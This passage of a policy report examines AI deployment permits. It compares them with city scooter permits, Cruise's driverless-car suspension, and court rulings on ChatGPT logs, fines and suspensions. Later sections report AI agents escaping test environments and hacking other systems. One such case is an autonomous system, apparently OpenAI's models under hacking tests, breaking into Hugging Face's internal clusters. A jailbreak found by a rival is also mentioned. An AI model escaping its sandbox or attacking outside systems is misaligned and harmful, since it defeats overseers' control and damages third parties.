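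It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for companies that store or process customers' data. For the storage and processing companies, the Act protects the contents of that data only if the company is not allowed to access them for any other purpose, so a developer that trains its models on customers' chats may not be covered.

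In December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of a shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI wanted to keep sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The shooter had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February, and the provincial government, victims and families sued OpenAI. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had relied on the Stored Communications Act, and that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

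The ruling concerned sealing court records, and OpenAI had to justify secrecy, so another developer might win with a better argument. If other judges go further and hold that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, users would have to rely mainly on the Constitution to keep federal officials from reading their chats.

The Fourth Amendment can apply when a government permit requires developers to screen conversations, although it does not restrict a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required private railways to test their crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents. The Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches but allowed them without warrants because their purpose was to keep trains safe rather than to prosecute the crews.

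Twelve years later, in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston*, the Court rejected a public hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients. The hospital had designed the tests with the police and used them to threaten the women with arrest. Together, the two cases suggest that compulsory screening of AI conversations would be easier to defend if the results went only to safety staff.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

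Courts have already made OpenAI hand over a great many conversations, but to publishers rather than a regulator. The New York Times and others are suing the company for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, which they accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

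Wang named three safeguards. The sample was at most about one in a thousand of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI kept, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the logs. Conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles were still relevant because OpenAI's fair use defence could depend on how people use ChatGPT generally.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he replied that ChatGPT users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that OpenAI kept them lawfully. He also found no rule requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

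A regulator should be careful about citing this decision. It concerned evidence in a private lawsuit, not a government search, and it came almost six months before *Chatrie* cast doubt on similar reasoning about voluntary sharing. Stein also reviewed Wang's rulings deferentially. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", a standard that rulings can meet without being the best available.

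In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, which dated from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered", and says the two sides still had to discuss privacy protections.

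In July the news organizations asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), adds their claim that OpenAI had removed so much from the 20 million logs that the court called the sample unusable. It also mentions an internal database of about 78 million conversations, possibly the one the March reports put at 88 million. The main copyright question was still undecided in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

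If the claim about the sample is right, a permit would face the same difficulty. Redactions to a conversation have to protect the user without hiding what the regulator needs to see. When the developer makes the redactions, outsiders can't easily tell whether it removed too much out of caution or to protect itself.

A regulator rarely needs every conversation. If one conversation in 100,000 involved serious misuse, a sample of 20 million would include about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14% if reviewers could find them all.

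### A chance to object

Developers also have privacy rights that do not depend on their users. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which Jump relied on against Los Angeles, concerned a city rule that made hotels record each guest's name, address, vehicle and other details, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

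The Supreme Court accepted that the city could make hotels keep the records, but it ruled, five to four, that a hotelier must be able to have a neutral person review a demand before being punished for refusing it. An officer could meet this requirement by issuing a subpoena, without showing any evidence of a crime, and the hotelier could ask a judge to cancel it. Most hoteliers would probably just hand over the register, so the rule would be a small burden on the police.

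The Court recognizes an exception for closely regulated industries, where owners can expect inspections without warning. *Patel* listed only four such industries, which were selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, even though they needed licences, because nothing inherent in running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Supporters of AI permits could argue that frontier models do pose such a risk. However, the Court wanted to keep the exception narrow, and a new industry with little history of inspection is unlikely to qualify.

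Airbnb used *Patel* against a demand that looks more like telemetry. In 2018 New York City passed a law to help it find illegal short-term rentals. The law required home-rental websites to report monthly on every listing in the city, including the host's name and address, the number of nights rented and the money earned. Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway sued, and in January 2019 Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect.

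Engelmayer found that the companies had a privacy interest in their own customer records, partly because a business has good reasons to keep them from competitors. The law gave the companies no chance to object to a particular demand, and it covered every host whether or not the city suspected anything. In *Sanchez*, by contrast, the trial judge had treated the demand's coverage of every ride as a point in the city's favour. The two judges were considering different people's rights, but it is hard to see why covering everyone should make a demand more reasonable in one case and less reasonable in the other.

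The city and Airbnb settled in 2020. Airbnb agreed to report quarterly instead of monthly, and to leave out hosts who rented only occasionally or offered only a private room. The city later required hosts to register and barred websites from taking bookings for unregistered hosts. The city found that it could enforce its rules with much less data once it also controlled who could operate.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

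A developer may accept that a regulator can see its information and still fear that the regulator will publish it. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information. The Constitution adds some protection, because trade secrets are property and the government must pay for property it takes.

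In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's plan to disclose test data the company had submitted to get its products approved. The Court said disclosure could be a taking that required payment if the company had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality. Disclosure was not a taking if the company had submitted the data after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because the company knew the terms when it applied. An AI permit should therefore specify in advance exactly what the regulator may publish.

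The First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say. States can generally require plain factual statements about a product, such as a warning label, but they have less power to require opinions on disputed subjects. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had acted against in each. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take public positions on contested political questions. California settled the next year and agreed not to enforce the requirements.

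A count of tokens or a description of a security breach looks like a plain fact, but a misuse rate is harder to classify because it depends on someone's judgment. A regulator should be able to require figures on attempts to break into a power grid, whereas a required figure for "misinformation" would be very close to the reporting requirement California lost in court. The regulator could reduce the legal risk by writing the definitions itself and asking developers only for the results under them. It could also keep the reports confidential, since the court gave weight to the fact that California's were public.

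### Whether a permit waives these rights

A company cannot waive its users' Fourth Amendment rights by accepting a permit. It could change its terms of service to say that the government will receive users' conversations, as Lyft's privacy policy did for location data, but *Chatrie* makes it doubtful that a court would treat users' agreement to those terms as real consent.

The company's own rights are a harder question. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally may not grant a benefit only to people who give up a constitutional right. Courts are more likely to allow a condition that is closely related to the reason for the permit. Scooter companies wanted to use the city's sidewalks, so data on where they left their scooters was plainly related, but no court decided whether that was enough to justify requiring it.

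A developer releasing a model from its own computers isn't asking to use public property. It could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government had made raisin growers hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court said that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand something in return. The government had relied on *Monsanto*, but Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished that case because raisins are not "dangerous pesticides."

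The waiver question may depend on whether judges think a frontier model is more like a pesticide or a raisin. The pesticide comparison seems right for test results on dangerous abilities, since the regulator wants safety data about the hazard that justifies requiring a permit. But the comparison is much weaker for records of what every customer typed.

Companies often give up rights they could have defended, as Jump did when its permit was about to expire. A developer with a model ready to launch would be under even more pressure. A right to object is therefore worth little unless the permit also lets the company keep operating while a judge considers the objection.

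The table gives the probable result for each layer of telemetry if a US court applied the decisions above.

| Layer | Users' privacy claim | Developer's best objection | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notices and test results | None, because they contain no customer data | Trade secrets | Allowed, if officials keep sensitive details confidential |
| Use by type of task | Very weak if every group is large | Trade secrets | Allowed |
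| Safeguard performance | Weak for totals, stronger if the law makes developers screen everyone | Compelled speech, for politically disputed categories | Allowed for cyberattacks and weapons, doubtful for misinformation |
| Incident reports | Weak without names or quotations | A definition too vague to follow | Allowed |
| Individual conversations | Strong | No chance to object, and the Stored Communications Act if it applies | Unlikely to survive as a routine demand |

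In Europe the main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about any identifiable person. A regulator needs a legal basis for collecting such data, may collect only what its purpose requires, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion and sex life, which people often discuss with chatbots. The GDPR does not cover anonymous totals. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that records with codes in place of names may also fall outside the GDPR when the recipient has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling could help a regulator that receives coded usage records without the key. It would do little for a regulator that receives full conversations, because the text itself can identify the user.

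### The data demand most likely to survive

No court has ruled on a standing demand for telemetry from an AI developer, so what follows is an inference from neighbouring cases.

The statute would name a purpose for each kind of data, such as deciding whether to raise a usage cap, and forbid other uses. Developers would send monthly totals that leave out any group with fewer than, say, 1,000 users, and they would describe incidents without quoting anyone. Officials would delete incident files after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless a court case or an open investigation required them.

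Individual conversations would stay with the developer, where an auditor could check a random sample with identifying details removed and take away only the results. This check is the least certain part of the design because an auditor working under a government order may count as the government. A court might therefore call the check a search and ask whether it was reasonable. *Skinner* suggests that such a search could be reasonable if its purpose is safety and the auditor does not pass users' names to the police.

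The regulator would issue a written demand for anything beyond the routine reports. The developer would then have perhaps ten days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand, with no penalty in the meantime. Developers could challenge the routine reports only once, when the regulator adopted the rule requiring them, so that challenges could not delay the reports every month.

Police would need a warrant to get a user's conversations, even if the regulator or its auditor already had them. Without that rule, police could use the safety permit to get around *Chatrie*, and judges would have good reason to treat the whole permit system as police surveillance.

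Emergencies make a strict version of that rule hard to defend. OpenAI removed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account for violent content in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Courts excuse the police from getting a warrant in a real emergency. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider alert the authorities when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. A permit could require developers to report such cases. It would have to define them narrowly, because developers facing penalties for not reporting would be tempted to report angry teenagers who pose no danger.

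## Enforcement: what penalties achieved

A city could respond to a broken permit condition by notifying the operator to fix the problem, fining it, impounding scooters, reducing its fleet, or suspending or revoking its permit. The City of San José's *Micro Mobility Violations and Citations* sets out a typical sequence. An operator that fixes a violation within a grace period gets no citation. After that, the city can fine it for each incident or each day. An operator that is slow to fix violations or commits them frequently risks further fines, impoundment or revocation.

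Cities mostly relied on the milder penalties. San Francisco impounded more than 500 scooters in spring 2018, but none had a permit. Santa Monica cut Bird's permitted fleet by a third, and Los Angeles suspended Jump, whose scooters stayed on the street while the company contested the decision. When a permit was due to expire within months, as in Paris, officials could simply decline to renew it.

### Fines in Chicago and San Francisco

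Chicago cited seven of its ten operators in July 2019, a month into its first pilot. Audacy's *Seven Scooter Companies Fined For Failing To Meet City Program Guidelines* reported that the maximum fine was $1,000 and that the city threatened to suspend or revoke the permits of companies that didn't improve. Inspectors had ridden the scooters, called the companies' helplines and searched their websites. When they repeated these checks in September, they cited four companies for taking more than two hours to deal with a complaint, compared with two companies in July. The inspectors may have checked more thoroughly the second time, but the first fines evidently did not put an end to slow responses.

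The City of Chicago could have fined companies more often, but it did not trust its data enough. Every company had trouble with its data feed. Some staff switched scooters on inside the warehouse, so the scooters appeared to be in the wrong place, and a scooter with a dead battery disappeared from the data while still on the sidewalk. By the city's figures, Jump averaged 427 scooters in June against a cap of 250, yet the city's evaluation lists no citation for exceeding a cap. Officials generally sent warnings instead, which also kept relations with the companies friendly.

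The city concluded that ten companies were too many to supervise and admitted three to a four-month pilot in 2020. It recorded 247 violations by Bird, eight by Lime and one by Spin, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *COVID likely reduced e-scooter use, despite more scooters and larger service area* (2021). Lime and Spin had received eight notices between them by the halfway point, and seem to have fixed most of the problems. Bird had 38 violations by then, 34 of them for putting out too few scooters or putting them in the wrong districts, and it added 209 in the second half. Either the fines cost Bird less than moving its scooters would have, or it was unable to comply.

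San Francisco fined companies much more. SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Evaluation Report* (2023), which the agency commissioned from consultants, counts 10,856 citations in 2022, or 6.15 for every 1,000 rides. The fine for breaking a permit condition could be as high as $500, according to SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Permit Program*. Even an average fine of $100 would have come to about 62 cents a ride.

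The consultants called San Francisco an outlier. Most of the six other cities they interviewed avoided citing their operators, partly out of worry that scooter rental might not survive as a business. The worry was reasonable, since Bird left San Francisco in February 2023 and filed for bankruptcy that December. San Francisco also softened its penalties in 2023 by giving discounts to companies that responded to badly parked scooters within an hour or two on average.

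There is little evidence that these fines led to lasting improvement. Slides from SFMTA (2022) show 9,465 complaints over 2,633,556 trips between July 2021 and October 2022, or 3.6 per 1,000 trips. In 2025 the city received more than 11,000 complaints about Lime alone, up from roughly 5,000 the year before, according to SFist's *City Extends Lime, Spin Permits But Doesn't Address Widespread Complaints* (2026). Lime's busiest month ever in the city was October 2025, with just over 260,000 trips, so it probably provided no more than about 3.1 million trips that year. That works out to at least 3.5 complaints per 1,000 trips, about the same rate as three years earlier.

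Fines may have kept the rate of bad parking from rising, and the 2023 discounts may have weakened the fines' effect. But the total number of badly parked scooters grew, and that matters more than the steady rate to someone in a wheelchair, who has to get past each one. San Francisco still extended both companies' permits in 2026.

### Locks and street design

The clearest success came from a change to the scooters themselves. In October 2021 Washington, D.C., began requiring every rental scooter to have a lock and riders to lock it to a bike rack or other street furniture. Researchers counted parked scooters around one busy intersection before and after the rule took effect. The share that obstructed pedestrians fell from 5.9% to 2.4%, and the share breaking any parking rule fell from 19% to 13%. The share at bike racks rose from about 3% to 40%.

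The count covered one neighbourhood and had no similar area without the lock rule for comparison, but the sharp move to bike racks is consistent with the locks having caused the improvement. The researchers had also tested a parking reminder in Lime's app. In Washington, rule-breaking fell from 19% to 3.8% among Lime scooters and only to 13% among other companies' scooters. In Auckland, New Zealand, a similar message made no clear difference, possibly because Lime's riders there already got simple reminders.

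The apparent result of Chicago's lock rule, introduced with the 2020 pilot, depends on the measure. Complaints per scooter per day were 75% lower than in 2019, but complaints per trip were about 50% higher. People took 0.59 trips per scooter per day in 2020, down from 3.3 in 2019. The city received 332 complaints over 821,615 trips in 2019, or one per 2,475 trips, and 337 over about 540,000 trips in 2020, or one per 1,600.

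The per-scooter figure is better for measuring clutter, because a parked scooter can obstruct people all day, while the per-trip figure is better for judging riders, who park once per trip. Neither figure is very reliable, because the two pilots differed in many other ways and nearly half of the 2020 reports were blank or described no specific breach of the rules.

In San Francisco's first pilot, most of the drop in complaints came before the locks could explain it. SFMTA received 1,091 complaints in April 2018 and 821 in May, when the scooters had no permits. It received 183 in November, a month into the pilot but before the locks seem to have made much difference. Under the permit, two companies had replaced three, and even in February they had only about 600 scooters available on a typical morning, roughly half the number the city believed had been there in spring. Complaints fell again,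 to 54 in January and 69 in February. The locks probably caused some of this second drop, although fewer people ride in winter and inspectors had issued 166 parking citations by the end of February.

Street design also matters. *Congested sidewalks* finds that riders comply with parking rules more often on blocks with more legal parking space. In 2022 San Francisco issued 234 citations for sidewalk riding away from the Embarcadero, the waterfront boulevard where it issued most of its other citations for this offense. Only 15 of the 234 were on streets with a dedicated bike lane. This suggests that people ride on the sidewalk when the road feels dangerous, but the figures do not show how many trips took place on each kind of street, and inspectors may have spent more time on some streets than others.

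Seattle Department of Transportation (2022) combined these approaches. It aimed to keep the share of scooters causing obstructions to 3% or less, and planned designated parking zones, competitive selection for the next permits, and fines where needed. Chicago also kept pressure on the companies after its pilots ended. The City of Chicago's *Scooter Sharing License Enforcement Procedures* (2022) gives a licensed company two hours to fix a problem, day or night.

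### Counting badly parked cars

The parking problem that cities worked to fix may have been smaller than it looked. Anne Brown, a planning researcher, and colleagues sent assistants to business districts in Austin, Portland, San Francisco, Santa Monica and Washington for three summer days, eight hours a day. The assistants made 3,666 observations, according to the University of Oregon's *PPPM's Anne Brown Debunks Myth of 'Scooter Clutter'*. A scooter or bike counted as badly parked if it blocked a curb ramp or left less than 32 inches of clear sidewalk, the US accessibility standard. For cars, the researchers counted only violations that could get in someone's way, such as double parking or blocking a crosswalk.

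Brenneis (2020) reports in *Cars park improperly substantially more than scooters or bikes* that 1.1% of scooters, 0.3% of bikes and 24.7% of motor vehicles were parked improperly. Later work by some of the same researchers found a rate of 1.7% for scooters, which hardly changes the comparison.

The contrast is less extreme after accounting for duration. Car violations tended to last five minutes or less, while most sidewalk violations lasted at least two hours. If each car violation lasted five minutes and each scooter violation two hours, the average obstruction would be about 1.2 minutes per car observed and 1.3 minutes per scooter observed. Cars still caused far more obstruction in total because there were many more of them. But a scooter on a narrow sidewalk may leave a wheelchair user no way around, whereas a driver can usually steer around a double-parked van.

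People also overestimate how many scooters are illegally parked. In the Washington study, the typical passer-by guessed that more than 30% broke the parking rules, but the true figure was 19% before the lock rule and lower afterwards. Many judged by neatness instead of access, and thought scooters standing at odd angles on a wide sidewalk were illegally parked. A regulator that relies on complaints will therefore tend to punish whatever annoys people most, which may not be what does the most harm. AI regulators could likewise punish a model too heavily for being rude to users.

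### Turning scooters off at night

Atlanta enforced a nighttime ban without having to catch offenders. On 9 August 2019, after several riders died that summer, the city banned rental scooters and e-bikes between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The companies' apps stopped unlocking the vehicles during those hours, so compliance was almost perfect without any fines.

Software had worked much less well in Chicago a few weeks earlier, when the city told companies to keep scooters out of a zone around a music festival. More trips ended inside the zone that weekend than on the following one, when parking there was allowed, although the zone's share of trips in the surrounding neighbourhood fell. Atlanta's rule applied to every scooter at once, so software needed only a clock to enforce it. Rules that depend on where each scooter is, like Chicago's, are much harder for software to enforce because they require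 accurate locations, which the companies there took time to get right.

A ban can be costly even when compliance is good. Researchers compared Uber travel times in central Atlanta with those in similar areas outside the city's scooter ban, for 45 days before and after it began. Evening car journeys in the centre took about 0.24 minutes longer per mile, an increase of roughly 10%, which adds 3.2 minutes to a typical 13.4-mile commute. After soccer matches at the city's main stadium, journeys took 37% longer. The researchers concluded that people who could not rent a scooter had gone by car, and estimated that this cost Atlanta's drivers between $3.5 million and $10.5 million a year.

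The design is good, because the comparison areas should reflect most other changes that August. But the effect seems surprisingly large. Atlanta had about 4 million scooter and e-bike trips a year, or 11,000 a day. In a city survey, 42% of riders said they would otherwise have gone by car. If that share switched to cars and a fifth of trips took place at night, the ban would have added only about 900 car trips a night across the city. That seems too few to slow all evening traffic by a tenth. The data also covered 7 p.m. to midnight, which includes two hours before the ban began each night. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size needs confirming somewhere else. The study did not measure how many injuries the ban prevented.

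### What Cruise left out

An inspector can count scooters without having to trust the operator much. Driverless cars are a closer test of a permit that depends on honest reporting. Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the cars were safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed the company to charge passengers. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet, and it did.

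On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the DMV, federal road safety officials and others the next day. According to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, the staff planned to play a video of the crash and let officials draw their own conclusions. Internet problems interrupted the video at some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The DMV said it saw footage only up to the first stop and learned what happened next from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the full video.

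On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended its permit the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

The fines came later and totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency for omitting the dragging from its crash reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of submitting a false report.

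The suspension did much more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. GM blamed the cost of the business and growing competition, so the suspension may only have made GM quit sooner. But if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it might have faced only a recall and a few difficult weeks.

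The omission was easier to discover because the car had recorded everything and several agencies were asking about the same crash, so one could notice what another had missed. An AI permit could create similar conditions by requiring developers to preserve records of serious incidents and by letting regulators in different countries compare the reports they receive.

### Who would catch an AI developer

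Residents detected many of the scooter violations for free and reported them by calling the city. An AI developer that exceeded its usage cap or quietly weakened a safeguard would not create an obvious nuisance like a blocked sidewalk, and most of its customers would be pleased to get more access.

Different parties could catch different breaches. A cloud provider would know if a developer was using far more computing power than its reported number of users could explain. Outside researchers could test safeguards through ordinary accounts. Rivals might be eager to do the same, as in June 2026, when another company found the jailbreak that led to export controls on Anthropic's models. An auditor could check whether the model on the servers was the one the regulator had approved. Only employees are likely to know if the company left something out of an incident report.

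California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. That is useful, but the Cruise case is a reason to expect only modest results. More than 100 people knew about the dragging, and apparently none of them called the DMV. Some probably assumed that a colleague already had.

The remaining source is the developer itself. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission has good reason to look into this, but a developer that kept quiet about a similar incident might have avoided an investigation. Companies will disclose less if disclosure reliably leads to an investigation and silence usually doesn't.

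US aviation partly addresses this problem by generally waiving the penalty for pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it to a confidential safety programme within ten days. An AI permit could reduce the fine for a breach that the developer reports promptly, much as San Francisco discounts fines for quick responses, and make the penalty for hiding a breach many times larger. The discount should not cover deliberate breaches, or developers could plan to break a rule and then report it promptly to get the lower fine.

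### Fines and revenue

A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than the company gains by breaking the rule:

fine × chance of paying > gain

OpenAI's finance chief said that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. It has probably grown since, but the calculations here use $20 billion, which is about $55 million a day, or $2.3 million an hour. The table shows how long a company of that size would take to earn back the maximum fines under three laws.

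| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, before it finished the tests its permit required. California's $1 million fine would not deter it even if it was certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would outweigh the gain as long as the chance of paying it was more than one in twelve. The EU maximum also rises with the company's revenue because it is set as a percentage. If the developer's revenue doubled, it would earn back the California fine in 13 minutes, but the EU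 fine would still take 11 days.

The size of a penalty depends heavily on how the law counts violations. Chicago could cite Bird twice a day for the same failure. If SB 53 counted each day of a breach separately, a year-long breach could cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $365 million, or 1.8% of that revenue. If the whole breach counted once, the company would pay $1 million. California would have to prove 600 violations to match the EU's maximum.

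Companies also face consequences other than fines. Cruise's fines were tiny, but the bad publicity and the loss of its permits were serious, and a developer that sells to banks and hospitals also has a reputation to protect. Defenders of low maximum fines can fairly add that the new laws are full of untested terms, so very large fines could punish honest mistakes. This is a good argument for low fines for late paperwork, but a much weaker one for low fines for deliberately false reports.

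California sued OpenAI in November 2026. A lawsuit has some advantages over a regulator's fine, because each side can demand the other's documents and a judge can order a company to change what it does as well as to pay. But a contested case can easily take two or three years, and developers replace their models every few months, so a judge may end up deciding whether a company handled a model properly long after everyone has stopped using it. The prospect of a suit can deter future breaches, but stopping one that is already happening requires a faster remedy.

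The European Commission has more options. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information, and the Cruise case suggests that regulators need this power most. When Bloomberg reported the planned investigations, the Commission had not yet fined a frontier developer under these powers, so nobody knows how close to the maximum its fines would be.

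### Suspending a model that people depend on

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Even for a hosted model, this would be complicated, because large developers also sell access through other companies' clouds, and some customers run automated agents unattended for hours. A developer would have to be able to stop all of these without, say, leaving a payroll half paid. It would need to practise shutdowns, as a hospital tests its backup generator. The switch would also need strong protection, because anyone who broke into it could shut down thousands of businesses at once.

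A complete shutdown, like Atlanta's night-time ban, is easy for software to enforce. Blocking only dangerous uses is closer to Chicago's festival zone, because the software has to classify each case and will sometimes get it wrong. An emergency law might therefore push regulators towards the most disruptive option, the one they can be sure will work.

Italy has tried something close to a suspension. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the activity of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that disguise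 a user's location also rose in Italy, so part of the recovery probably came from people getting around the block.

The order got OpenAI to make changes and disrupted programmers' work only briefly. But ChatGPT was then four months old, and few businesses had built anything important on it. A suspension in late 2026 could stop customer service lines, hospital paperwork and software that runs without human supervision. Many of the people affected would not know which model their supplier used.

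Sceptics conclude that no regulator would dare to suspend a frontier model. San Francisco extended Lime's scooter permit after complaints had doubled, and much less was at stake there. England kept extending its scooter trials because towns had come to rely on them. An AI developer facing suspension would say that hospitals were about to lose a vital tool, and some hospitals would agree. Officials could never prove that a suspension had prevented a disaster, while the disruption it caused would be in the news that evening. Developers can foresee this, so the threat of suspension might not influence them much.

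Regulators do take drastic action when the danger is vivid enough. In June 2026, US officials stopped access to Anthropic's Fable with one letter and very little notice. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 Max after two crashes killed 346 people. Airlines had hundreds of the planes in service, yet most authorities kept them grounded for more than a year and a half. The 737 Max example is only partly reassuring, because the grounding came only after the second crash, and US officials were among the last to order it.

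Whether a suspension is worthwhile depends on what customers can use instead. Suppose 500,000 businesses would each lose $100 a day without a model. A ten-day suspension would cost them $500 million. If officials thought leaving the model on for those ten days had a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the suspension would prevent an expected loss of $200 million, and they would probably leave the model on. But if the businesses could switch to an earlier approved model that did nine tenths of the job, the suspension would cost only $50 million, and officials could easily justify it. Similarly, when Cruise lost its permits, passengers in San Francisco could still take a taxi or a driverless car from its rival Waymo.

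The regulator's threats would also be more credible if it could impose penalties between a fine and a full shutdown. The table adapts the scooter penalties to a hosted model.

| Scooter penalty | Possible AI equivalent | Effect on existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to correct | A deadline for repairing a safeguard | None |
| Fine | A percentage of revenue | None directly |
| Smaller fleet | A ban on new customers, or lower limits for heavy users | Small for most of them |
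| Impoundment | Removal of one ability, such as controlling a computer | Serious for those who rely on it |
| Suspension | Withdrawal until the developer fixes the problem, with an earlier model left running | Worse results for a while |
| Revocation | Permanent withdrawal after a notice period | A forced move to another model |

The ban on new customers looks especially useful. It costs the developer money every day, unlike a fine that it can earn back within hours, and nobody loses a service they already depend on. Santa Monica's limits on Lyft worked similarly, letting the company keep its scooters but not add more until its performance improved. The ban would do little in an emergency, when the danger comes from people who already have access. The regulator would then have to suspend the model, and customers would cope much better if the permit had already required the developer to test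 the switch to an earlier one.

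## What a deployment permit does not reach

San Francisco, Chicago and Portland used permits to limit how many scooters companies could rent out. The permits did not cover privately owned scooters, which anyone could still buy.

In Britain most scooters were private. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road safety charity, estimated in 2022 that people in the UK owned at least 750,000 of them, while the official rental trials had a little over 20,000. Even if each private scooter made only a tenth as many trips as a rental one, private trips would have outnumbered rental trips by about three to one. Rental scooters had insurance and a top speed of 15.5 mph, and their riders needed a driving licence. Shops could legally sell much faster scooters to anyone, although riding them on public roads was illegal. Police seized thousands of these scooters, but scooter collisions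 still caused 1,387 recorded casualties in 2023, including six deaths, not much better than in 2021.

Paris removed its 15,000 rental scooters in 2023 after a public vote, but French shops had sold about 760,000 scooters in 2022. Deaths among riders of scooters and similar small electric vehicles still rose across France, from 35 in 2022 to more than 40 in each of the next two years. Those figures include cities that kept rental scooters, so they don't show whether Paris became safer.

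France regulates private scooters partly by requiring that they be built to go no faster than 25 km/h. That rule needs enforcing only once, at the shop, whereas Britain's ban on riding them required police to catch people one at a time. A permit for releasing AI models has a weakness similar to the ban's, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, after other people have downloaded it, or from a country where the permit has no force.

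### A break-in during a test

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected passwords and moved into several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 actions and concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it did not know whose system it was.

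Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it while the company was testing their hacking abilities. It later added that the more capable model involved was a research prototype "never intended for public release".

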